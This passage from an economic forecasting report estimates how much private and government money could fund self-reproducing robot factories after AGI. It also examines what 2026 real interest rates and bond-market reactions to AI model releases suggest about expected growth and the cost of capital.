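| Low | $100 billion | 0.3% | 3.2 | 4.5 | 11.9 |
| Middle | $500 billion | 1.5% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 9.3 |
| High | $1.65 trillion | 5% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 7.3 |

The low case is about two and a half times the reported figure for 2025. It could happen if AI computing continued to take most of the available capital, or if AGI arrived shortly after a stock-market crash.

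The middle case matches the peak of the telecoms boom, which Wachter and Wachter put at about 1.5% of GDP. It is also somewhat less than the $645 billion that the five technology companies will have added to their yearly spending between 2023 and 2026. A lower figure seems reasonable because those companies could pay for the first years of the AI boom from large existing profits, which most robot makers don't have. But a robot that pays for itself in about a year is a much better investment than a railway was, and lenders now have experience financing enormous projects.

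For the high case, the closest precedents are Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s. According to *Financing the AI boom*, both were more than five times as large, relative to GDP, as the AI boom when it stood at about 1%. If robot factories drew investment on that scale and computing took another 3.4% of GDP, the two together would equal nearly half of today's private investment in the United States. Investors could supply more if they were convinced of the returns, but that would take a great deal of money away from housing and other industries.

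Investors are unlikely to provide the full sum on the first day. The AI boom took about three years to reach its present size. If funding for robot factories rises steadily over three years, both dates come 1.1 to 1.3 years later in every case. The delay would be shorter if investors started before AGI, as they did with data centres.

It also makes an early crash more damaging. In the middle case, if funding stops for good after two years of the build-up, the start date moves from year 2.6 to year 3.1. If funding stops after one year, the sector has only about $100 billion of capital and takes until year 4.8 to reach the threshold by reproducing itself. Both dates assume that the sector can reproduce itself. If it still had to buy essential parts from ordinary firms, it would need cash, and without it might have to wait for investors to return, as the Northern Pacific did.

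## Estimating what governments would supply

A government can keep paying for factories after investors have become too worried to continue, and it can order things that no private customer wants, such as missiles. It can also waste money on factories that investors would have built anyway. If robots earn back their price in about a year, most robot factories won't need a subsidy. A forecaster should count public money only where total investment would be lower without it.

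Military rivalry is the clearest motive for government funding, because armies are the main customers for weapons and a government doesn't need an arms factory to make a profit. Fear of falling behind in civilian industry is a weaker motive, though American officials already describe robots in military terms. In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told executives that robots were the coming arms race, according to notes that Politico obtained and Global Times quoted in *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026).

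Governments also support projects that are too large or risky for private lenders, though this support can end as suddenly as private funding. The United States set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support big energy projects that industry considered too uncertain, but it closed in 1986. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Stine (2009) blames falling energy prices, environmental problems, poor management and a lack of support from the Reagan administration.

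### What each kind of support adds

Suppose a government announces $10 billion for robot factories. If it builds them itself, or gives grants to firms that could not otherwise afford to build them, investment rises by about $10 billion. If the firms would have built them anyway, the grants may only raise their profits.

A $10 billion government loan can pay for the same factories, but a forecaster should leave out any part that replaces a bank loan. With a guarantee, the government promises to cover lenders' losses. If borrowers default on a tenth of $10 billion in guaranteed loans and the lenders recover half of that, the guarantee costs taxpayers $500 million, a twentieth of the investment it supported. The budget cost of a guarantee therefore greatly understates the investment it supports, and the announced limit overstates it if few firms borrow.

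When a government buys a company's shares, the company gets money to spend only if the shares are new. China's guidance funds are also harder to count, because they invest public money alongside other investors' money. Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) reports that a new national fund started with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) from the central government and aims to mobilise 1 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) reports that the other planned contributors include local governments, state-owned companies, financial institutions and private investors. Part of the 1 trillion yuan should therefore be counted as private investment.

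A promise to buy can raise investment before any money changes hands, because a manufacturer can use the order to get a bank loan. Chinese government departments accounted for more than 40% of the country's electric vehicle sales between 2009 and 2017, according to The Wire China. Manufacturing has a capital-output ratio of 2, so an army's promise to buy $10 billion of drones every year could justify about $20 billion of factories and machines across the supply chain, if there was no spare capacity. A single $10 billion order would justify much less, since the factories might be idle the following year. The drones don't count towards the autonomous sector's capital unless they are used in its factories or mines.

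Finally, a government can tell firms what to make or forbid them to buy abroad, at almost no cost to its budget. In July 2026 the United States banned foreign-made humanoid robots, according to AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). The ban may persuade investors to build humanoid factories in America, but each dollar will probably buy less there. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China.

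### Megaprojects, war borrowing and China's investment rate

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon, each cost 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year, by Stine's figures. That share of today's GDP is about $132 billion. The government could have afforded more, since the Manhattan Project took only 1% of federal spending in its peak year and Apollo took 2.2%. The figures are better evidence of what the US government will pay for one urgent project.

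Stine points out that both projects responded to a foreign threat, had a concrete goal, and had the government as their customer. Federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s had several conflicting goals and had to produce something that private buyers wanted. Its funding peaked at 0.1% of GDP. The Manhattan Project is the closer comparison for factories that make military drones, and energy research for those that make warehouse robots.

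The original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much.

The US government borrowed over 60% of GDP in total during the Second World War, according to Situational Awareness. Spread over four years, that is over 15% of GDP a year, which is more than Binder's rough ceiling of 13% for physical investment. So a sufficiently determined government could probably borrow all the money robot factories could absorb, and would run short of machinery before money.

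However, much of the wartime borrowing paid for soldiers, fuel and ammunition, so it is a poor guide to how much a government would spend on factories. The government also rationed consumer goods and stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed factories and materials for the war and left households with savings to lend to the government. Without such laws, a government that borrowed on this scale would bid against its own consumers, and much of the money would go into higher prices.

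China has invested more than 40% of its GDP for two decades, according to Aschenbrenner. The American share is about half that, even including government investment. China therefore shows that a large country can invest at a very high rate for a long time without being at war. But the 40% doesn't measure public spending, because it includes private companies' investment and a great deal of housing. It also doesn't show how quickly another country could reach that rate. Binder estimates that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, so to invest 40% they would have to consume about a quarter less.

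*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, gives a better measure of what the Chinese state itself contributes. It estimates that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries cost the equivalent of about 4% of GDP a year. The same economists put the cost at 4.4% in 2023, including 2.0% for cash subsidies, in a passage quoted in Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *China’s Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America*. CSIS's *Red Ink*, which uses deliberately cautious methods, estimates at least 1.73% for 2019, which is still four times the Manhattan Project's share.

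But China spreads the money thinly. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* cites research showing that more than 98% of companies with A-shares, the ordinary shares traded on mainland exchanges, received subsidies in 2020. Much of the support goes to production that would have happened anyway or that nobody needs. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that these policies steer resources to the wrong firms, lowering China's productivity by about 1.2%.

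### What governments were paying for robots in 2025 and 2026

China appears to give robot makers the most help, but the amount is hard to find out. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the government allocated over $20 billion to robotics in late 2024 and early 2025, through grants, loans, tax credits and state venture capital. The government may not have spent all of it yet, and the loans have to be repaid. Even if China had spent the whole sum on automated factories in one year, it would have been only 0.06% of US GDP.

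When Chinese officials announced the national guidance fund in March 2025, they expected it to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, according to IFR's *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025). That is about $7 billion a year, which robotics will have to share with AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. Earlier guidance funds had raised only 4.76 trillion yuan of a planned 11 trillion by the first quarter of 2020, according to the encyclopaedia article *China Government Guidance Fund*. If the new fund raises the same share of its target, it will bring in about $3 billion a year for all its industries together.

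Its three regional funds, worth over 50 billion yuan each, had completed registration by the end of December 2025, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025). They were then ready to start investing, but still far from having built anything.

The Chinese cities of Beijing and Guangzhou have each launched their own $1.4 billion robotics fund, and Guangzhou began paying 20% of the price of locally made robots in 2014. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that such subsidies encourage firms to exaggerate their purchases, so a city's spending may not correspond to working robots. State-run companies also support the industry by buying robots. In 2025, the telecoms company China Mobile bought $17 million of humanoid robots from several makers, including Unitree, in which it is an investor. But Grant-Chapman and colleagues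 think that commercial advantages, such as nearby parts suppliers and a vast number of factories to sell to, have arguably mattered more than policy.

In the United States, the main civilian measures have been trade restrictions. President Trump signed a proclamation on 28 October 2026 that treats imports of robots and industrial machinery as a threat to national security (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). He ordered trade talks first. If they fail, he may impose tariffs or quotas, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production. The estimate should include no money from this programme until somebody funds it.

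The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year and $53.6 billion for autonomous systems and drones in 2027, according to Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026). The 2027 request is 0.16% of GDP. Congress may approve less, and most of what it approves could go to finished drones and research. Robohub notes that the department's mandate does not include helping firms mass-produce robots for civilian use. Venture investors put a record $19.8 billion into defence technology in the first quarter of 2026, which Robohub links to federal priorities. If that is right, a request can attract private money before the government has spent any of its own.

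Estimates for programmes in the Gulf, Japan, South Korea and Europe should likewise count only what each government has paid out for machines and buildings, excluding private contributions and anything meant for computing. Gulf sovereign wealth funds could move quickly, since they already own large portfolios and need no new taxes or debt. But to pay for a robot factory they might have to sell shares or bonds, and the buyers would then be supplying the cash.

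### Whether rivalry would force governments to invest

Binder expects competition between states to keep investment high. He argues that military power depends on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy would need no workers to make weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival.

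In the seeding model, governments have a further reason to invest early, which is that catching up later costs more. The autonomous sector's capital is proportional to the investment share, so a country that invests twice as much as an otherwise equal rival has twice as much autonomous capital at every date. Suppose two countries each have America's GDP and a self-reproduction rate of 0.6, and one invests 1% of GDP a year while the other invests 0.5%. After three years, the first has $2.8 trillion of autonomous capital and the second has $1.4 trillion. The second country could have kept level by investing another $500 billion over those three years, but catching up all at once afterwards would cost it $1.4 trillion.

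This doesn't mean that both governments will invest heavily. If each expects the other to match every increase, both have a good reason to agree on limits, as AI 2040 recommends, because they would give up consumption without gaining a lead. Binder's point about policing every other country is a strong argument that an agreement wouldn't last forever, but even a temporary one could affect the start date. An agreement that held for five years and then collapsed could delay the start by about five years.

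Governments can also respond to a rival by keeping its products out. The American ban and the October proclamation both respond to foreign competition, but neither funds a factory. They could slow down the first American factories, because the United States imports most types of robots and industrial machinery. So far, rivalry over civilian robots has led to more trade policy than investment in the United States.

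Debt would be a serious obstacle only to very large programmes. If the US government borrowed 0.4% of GDP a year for five years, it would add $660 billion to its debt. At 4% a year it would add $6.6 trillion, or 20% of today's GDP, on top of existing debt roughly equal to a year's GDP. If the factories worked, growth would eventually make that debt small relative to GDP, but lenders would have to wait several years to learn whether they did.

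Public opposition is harder to judge. People who expect to lose their jobs to robots have little reason to pay taxes for more of them. Binder worries that governments with automated industries would no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, and could ignore them, as some oil-rich states do. But a government deciding whether to pay for the first factories wouldn't yet have income from automated industries, so voters would have the most influence in the early years, when outside money matters most to the start date.

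A government could avoid needing voters' support by keeping the spending secret. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the Manhattan Project what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about it. But that was during a war, and a large network of mines, power plants and robot factories would be much harder to hide.

Regulation could slow construction whoever pays for it, though a government that wants the factories can waive its own rules, as in AI 2027.

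### A range for public money

The three cases below are for an American programme and count only money spent on factories and machines. Dates are in years after AGI, assuming full funding from the first day, no private investment, g = 0.6 and κ = 3.

| Case | Precedent | Share of GDP | Yearly sum | Start date | Doubling date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Federal energy research at its peak | 0.1% | $33 billion | 4.9 | 12.5 |
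| Middle | Manhattan Project and Apollo at their peaks | 0.4% | $132 billion | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| High | China's whole industrial policy | 4% | $1.3 trillion | 0.6 | 6.4 |

The low case would need only a modest change in policy. It lies between China's reported $20 billion for robotics and the Pentagon's 2027 request, although neither is mainly for automated factories.

The middle case requires a government to treat robot factories as a single national project with a clear purpose, most likely a military one. Spending might also take years to reach its full level. Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, and NASA's budget peaked in 1966. If money for robot factories rose steadily over five years to 0.4% of GDP, the start date would move from year 2.8 to year 4.8.

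The high case is much less likely. China spends this share of its GDP on supporting many industries, but the United States would have to spend the same share on one. That is about a third of what Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing. The government would probably spend this much only during a war or if it feared one. It might spend more in a long war, but spending above Binder's 13% would mostly raise prices.

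The effect of public money depends heavily on how much private investors are spending. Public money in the middle case would bring the start date forward by less than three months if they were already putting $500 billion a year into robot factories, but by more than a year if they were investing only $100 billion a year, perhaps after a stock-market crash.

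## Using real interest rates as evidence and as a cost

People who expected to be far richer in ten years would want a high return for lending money until then. Long-term interest rates are therefore some evidence of the growth lenders expect. They also affect what a factory, a power station or a robot costs its owner each year, and a rise in rates would increase some of these costs much more than others.

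### Why fast growth or extinction should raise rates

Suppose a household spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend the same next year. It might want 1% interest to lend money, because people prefer to have things sooner. If it expects to spend $65,000 next year, an extra $100 will matter less to it then, so it will want a much higher rate. When everyone expects to grow richer, more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so the interest rate rises until borrowing and lending are equal.

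The equation for this needs four numbers, all of them yearly rates except γ. Impatience is ρ, the growth of consumption is x, and the risk that everybody dies is m. The last number, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer. Somebody who spends c values one more dollar in proportion to c^(−γ), so if γ is 1, doubling a person's spending halves the value of an extra dollar. A dollar that arrives in a year is therefore worth e^(−ρ − γx − m) times as much as a dollar today. A lender who receives e^r dollars for each dollar lent breaks even when

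e^r × e^(−ρ − γx − m) = 1

which gives

r = ρ + γx + m

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. With ordinary growth, a 10% yearly risk of extinction would raise the rate from 3% to 13%, because people who may not live to collect a repayment have little reason to lend. The rate depends heavily on γ, which nobody knows precisely. If γ is 2, growth of 30% implies a rate of 61%.

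Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using this relationship to forecast AI. They consider AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction, and point out that both would raise real rates. In their original post, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either such AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

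The argument works only if interest rates follow expected growth, and several earlier studies had found a weak or negative link. Chow and colleagues think those studies measured real rates poorly because they subtracted a statistical estimate of inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. Chow's team instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields over 10, 15 and 20 years went with faster GDP growth over the same periods. The team found a similar link using professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

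The paper's June 2026 version keeps the main argument and the cross-country result, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2025) in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. It also allows that uncertainty about AI could make people save more, which would lower rates.

This is reasonable evidence about ordinary changes in growth. But the periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than points on the charts. Growth in rich countries over a decade or two has also varied by only a few percentage points, so the claim that 30% growth would bring real interest rates of around 30% rests almost entirely on the theory.

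### Why a small chance of AGI barely shows

The equation treats future growth as certain. If growth is uncertain, investors average a bond's value across the possible futures, which makes yields much less sensitive to AGI than the equation implies. A bond that repays $100 is worth very little to people who have become enormously rich, so nearly all of its value today comes from the futures in which growth stays ordinary.

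The table uses the same equation, with ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%. It shows what bonds should yield if investors see some chance that consumption growth will jump to 30% five years from now and stay there.

| Chance of the jump | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 14.3% | 10.6% |
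| Certain | 17.0% | 26.3% |

A 30-year yield of 3% is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of explosive growth, but it is only weak evidence against a 10% chance. The 10-year yield also moves more than the 30-year yield unless explosive growth is very likely.

### Where real yields stood in late 2026

The yields on TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), the US government's inflation-linked bonds, are the usual measure of long-term real rates. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, that yield corresponds to consumption growth of 1.9% a year, which is about normal.

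The 30-year real yield averaged 2.66% in April, according to St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). By August it had passed 3%, close to its highest since the 2008 financial crisis, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). In late November the ordinary 30-year yield was 5.295%, slightly above its August level, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), so the real yield was probably still about 3%.

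These ordinary-looking levels followed a steep rise. The nominal 10-year yield went from 3.97% in late February to 5.07% in early December, and in September Chinn (2026, *Is It Real?*) found that most of the increase up to then was in real yields. If AI caused a full percentage point of the rise, the calculation behind the table implies that investors went from ignoring the jump to giving it about a 13% chance.

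AI probably explains much less than that. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They think inflation and government deficits matter more. A fifth of a percentage point corresponds to a chance of less than 3%.

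Others disagree about why interest rates are higher. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says the main reason is better growth prospects, as Brown and Irwin (2026) report in *What higher interest rates are telling us*. The economist Robin Brooks blames the budget deficit. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) points out that long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, though yields should have fallen too if AI had been holding them up. But three weeks earlier, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points during an AI scare, despite two high inflation reports that would normally have raised it (Yardeni (2026), *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). These two episodes point in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence for either explanation.

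Deficits don't explain the earlier part of the rise very well either. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, which rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025. They added up its movements in the three days around each of 52 pieces of budget news, and these accounted for only about 20% of the increase. Around AI news, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, and Christensen and Rudebusch call its overall rise a puzzle.

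### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi had already found the same surprising fall around AI news. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They tracked yields on ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of 1 to 30 years and on TIPS with maturities of 2 to 20 years. Their windows covered the 15 or 30 trading days on either side of a release. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so the windows overlap heavily, and they therefore used a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the nearby releases.

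Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model. To check whether this was a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they adjusted for the number of bonds tested, the p-value (the probability of a result this extreme if releases had no effect) was about 4% for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about when companies release models, gave 8% and 15%, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

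The result was clearer when Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by how forecasts changed around them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median predicted date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, with a p-value of 0.7% for the shorter window. The pattern held when they dropped any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, an event that could also have moved yields.

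Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to it. They are much less sure what investors believe. In the simplest model, with γ at 2, a fall of this size means the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points, which would mean people became much more pessimistic about their future standard of living as AI improved. Alternatively, each release could have lowered the yearly chance investors assign to an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points. They find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

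Another reason for caution is that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the same releases. If investors were learning something important about AI, it is strange that the news affected 20-year government bonds but not the main supplier of AI chips. The study by Christensen and Rudebusch is only a partial check because it uses nearly the same release dates. Its three-day windows do leave less room for unrelated news.

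### Low yields without doubts about AGI

The simplest explanation for ordinary yields is that most investors do not expect explosive growth. This is compatible with the huge sums they are putting into AI, because a data centre can be very profitable in an economy that grows by 3% a year. The 2.7-fold rise in AI productivity that Wachter and Wachter inferred from capital spending is also far short of an economy that doubles every year or two.

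But yields could also stay low if investors did expect AGI. The equation uses consumption growth among people who buy bonds, and they might not share in the gains. If AI enriches the owners of AI companies while everyone else fears for their wages, ordinary savers will want more safe assets and accept a lower return on them. In a newer model by the economist Caleb Maresca, the safe rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This explanation fits the event study well, because it implies that good news about AI lowers yields.

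Caution could have a similar effect. If growth is uncertain, the equation acquires another term:

r = ρ + γx + m − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

Here σ is the yearly uncertainty about consumption, measured as a standard deviation. In an ordinary year σ is perhaps 2%, and with γ at 2 the new term lowers the rate by about 0.1 points. If AI raised σ to 10%, the term would lower the rate by 3 points, enough to cancel a 1.5-point increase in expected growth. However, Andrews and Farboodi tried to separate this effect from the others and found that uncertainty explained very little of the fall in yields around releases. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the investment manager PIMCO, gives caution a larger role. PIMCO estimates that about half the fall came from lower term premia, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, and thinks precautionary saving could keep rates down for some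 time.

Some investors may believe in AGI but have no good way to trade on it. Someone who expects real yields to rise can borrow a long-term inflation-linked bond, sell it, and buy it back later at a lower price. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth $41 at a 3% yield and $22 at 5%, so the potential profit is large. But if yields fall first, as they tended to around model releases, the investor needs cash to cover the losses. Buying shares in AI companies is easier and may pay off sooner. A household that expects to be rich could borrow and spend now, but no bank will lend against a belief about AGI. And nobody can profit from predicting extinction. So the views of a well-informed minority could affect share prices long before they affected bond yields. In March 2026, before most of this year's rise in yields, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative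 AI* (2026) still raised the question of why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mostly gives people more of what they already have, extra money will quickly become less valuable to them, as the equation assumes. But if AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as a treatment for ageing, money could be worth more to them after AGI than before. They would then save to buy them, and rates might not rise at all.

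These explanations are hard to tell apart using the yields alone. Low yields should therefore make a forecaster somewhat more doubtful that explosive growth is close, but they are much weaker evidence than the gap between 3% and 31% suggests.

### Models that disagree about the size and direction

Maresca's earlier model gives the opposite result from the newer one. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI takes over all human labour on the day it arrives, and households receive shares of the AI workforce according to their wealth at that moment. Every household therefore has a reason to accumulate capital beforehand. A household that lends money gives up capital that would have earned it a larger share, so it wants compensation.

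The table shows real interest rates in the first year after households begin to expect AI. The two columns for each bond use different forecasts of when AI will arrive, one based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates and the other on Metaculus. In both cases, productivity grows by 30% a year after AI arrives.

| How AI labour is divided | 1-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
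|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, whatever a household's wealth | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| In proportion to wealth | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Strongly in favour of the rich | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

The first row leaves out competition for wealth, so it shows the effect of expected growth alone. If investors shared these forecasters' views and behaved as the equation assumes, the 30-year real yield should be between 5.7% and 7.2%, about twice its actual level. With competition included, the one-year rate should be 10% to 16%. In early December 2026, two-year Treasuries yielded only 4.86%, before subtracting inflation. Either most investors do not have these expectations or the competition is much weaker than the model assumes.

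There are good reasons to think it is weaker. In the model, households save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The total amount of AI labour is also fixed, so one household can gain a larger share only at another's expense. In an industrial explosion, factories would produce more robots and computing every year. Households would have much less reason to compete, because any that missed the first distribution could buy them later.

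Other economists expect rates to fall because AI enriches people who save a large share of their income, as in Caballero's model of an AI bubble. Whether their extra saving would outweigh the demand for new capital depends on how profitable the robots are. If robot factories could use all the extra savings at a return of 50% a year, nobody would need to lend at 2%.

Both of Maresca's models also show why the yield on a safe bond can be a bad guide to what a robot maker would pay for capital. In the newer model, the safe rate falls to near zero, but the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A forecaster who looked only at Treasury yields would think capital was cheap when a robot start-up would have to offer shareholders more than 20% a year. In the earlier model, bond rates are high, but households accept a low return on factories because owning capital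 gives them a claim on AI labour, so money for factories would be plentiful.

### What a higher rate does to robots and power plants

The owner of a machine has to recover its price over its working life and also pay a return to whoever provided the money. If the machine lasts n years and the cost of capital is r, the equal yearly payment that covers both is

yearly cost = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

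At an interest rate of 5%, a $30,000 robot that lasts three years costs about $11,000 a year. At 20%, it costs $14,200, or 29% more. The same increase in the rate roughly triples the yearly cost of a power plant that lasts 30 years, from $65 to $201 for every $1,000 spent on building it.

| Asset | Working life | Yearly cost per $1,000 at 5% | Yearly cost per $1,000 at 20% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
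| Robot | 3 years | $367 | $475 | 29% |
| AI server | 4 years | $282 | $386 | 37% |
| Factory | 10 years | $130 | $239 | 84% |
| Power plant | 30 years | $65 | $201 | 209% |

The working lives are illustrative, but any others would give the same pattern. Most of what the robot's owner pays is the price of the robot rather than interest, while the power plant's owner spreads the price over decades and pays interest throughout. At a 5% interest rate, the plant's first ten years of income account for half of its value to an investor. At 20%, they account for 84%, and income after the twentieth year adds almost nothing.

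Construction delays make the difference larger. If an investor pays for a power plant three years before it opens, interest adds 16% to the price at a 5% rate and 73% at a 20% rate. A robot that leaves the factory within weeks of payment avoids nearly all of this added interest.

High rates also change what people build. Suppose a company can put up a solid building for $1,000 that lasts 30 years, or a flimsy one for $600 that lasts ten. At a 5% rate, the solid building costs $65 a year including interest, and the flimsy one $78. At 20%, they cost $201 and $143. The flimsy building becomes cheaper once the rate passes about 8%. This gives an economic reason for the cheap, short-lived machines that Binder lists among the ways to raise the self-reproduction rate. High rates would also favour gas-fired power stations over solar panels and nuclear plants, because the owners of gas-fired stations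 pay for much of their energy as they burn the fuel, while the owners of solar panels and nuclear plants pay for nearly everything in advance.

Robots could still be worth buying at very high interest rates. The rate would have to exceed 120% before the yearly cost of a $30,000 robot reached a manual worker's $40,000 wage, leaving aside the robot's electricity, repairs and computing. Higher rates would also make electricity more expensive, but not by enough to matter to the robot's owner. At Aschenbrenner's price of about $1,000 per kilowatt for gas-fired capacity, the plant needed to supply a robot that draws one kilowatt would cost $201 a year instead of $65, before fuel.

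Expensive capital would cause more trouble for businesses that use a lot of power or long-lived equipment per dollar of sales, such as aluminium smelters and mines, whose products the autonomous sector needs. A power company might also refuse to build a plant that would take decades to pay for itself, even if robot owners were willing to pay high prices today. The robot owners could solve this by signing long contracts or paying for the plant themselves, but that would use money they could have spent on robots.

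An investment boom can raise these costs by itself. Economists at AMRO, a body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, examined 14 bond sales by the five large technology companies. The 10-year real yield rose by about 0.03 percentage points more on announcement days than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). Each sale had a tiny effect, some of which may not last. But the five companies issued about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and the high funding cases for robot factories would require several times that much every year.

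### Which yields to watch and which rate to use

The 10-year TIPS yield is a good starting point, but a better measure is the forward rate for the second five years, which can be calculated from the 5-year and 10-year yields. It covers the period when an AGI that is a few years away would have its effect. In the example above, a 10% chance of explosive growth starting in five years raises the 10-year yield from 3% to 3.8% and the forward rate to 4.6%. A 25% chance raises the forward rate to 7.2%. Very short-term rates are less useful because they mainly follow central bank policy.

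A rise in long-term real interest rates of less than one percentage point is weak evidence of anything to do with AGI. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate that these rates rise by about a quarter of a point when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP, so larger deficits could explain a rise of that size. A rise of two points or more would be stronger evidence, particularly if yields on inflation-linked bonds rose together in several countries, deficit forecasts had not changed much, and yields rose on good AI news. But yields can rise in many countries partly for local reasons. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs had reached their highest in more than a decade across major economies, as both AI companies and governments sold more bonds. One investor quoted by 金融界 thought that defence, energy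 and infrastructure mattered more than AI in Europe.

A fall in yields is harder to interpret. It could mean that investors have become less hopeful about growth, or that they expect AI to make other people rich. Share prices can help distinguish the two. If AI shares fall too, that suggests disappointment, while a rise in AI shares fits Maresca's newer model better.

The cost of capital also has to be consistent with the growth in the forecast. In the seeding model, with an investment share of 1% and a self-reproduction rate of 0.6, the autonomous sector adds about 1 percentage point to the growth of total output at the start date, 6 points in the fifth year and 30 points at the doubling date. The average over the first ten years is nearly 12 points. If consumption grew as fast as output and lenders believed the forecast, they would want about 15% a year for a 10-year loan made on the first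 day. A forecast that combines this growth with power plants financed at 5% therefore assumes that lenders do not expect the growth.

That assumption may be fair for the first year or two, judging by yields in 2026, and companies that borrowed early at fixed rates would keep the advantage for decades. It becomes less plausible once output is visibly accelerating, because investors who could buy factories that reproduce themselves at 60% a year would not lend to anyone else at 5%. Competition for their money would pull other rates up towards that return, minus an allowance for risk, even if consumption grew more slowly than output. Consumption might do so because the sector sells nothing to consumers in the seeding model, and by the equation alone this would keep rates down.

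A practical approach is to use today's interest rates plus a risk premium until about the start date, and at least 15% to 20% for anything built later. At those higher rates, the forecaster should expect fewer long-lived power plants and buildings than today's mix of investment suggests, and check whether the self-reproduction rate still holds with fewer of them.

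## Dividing money between AI computing and physical automation

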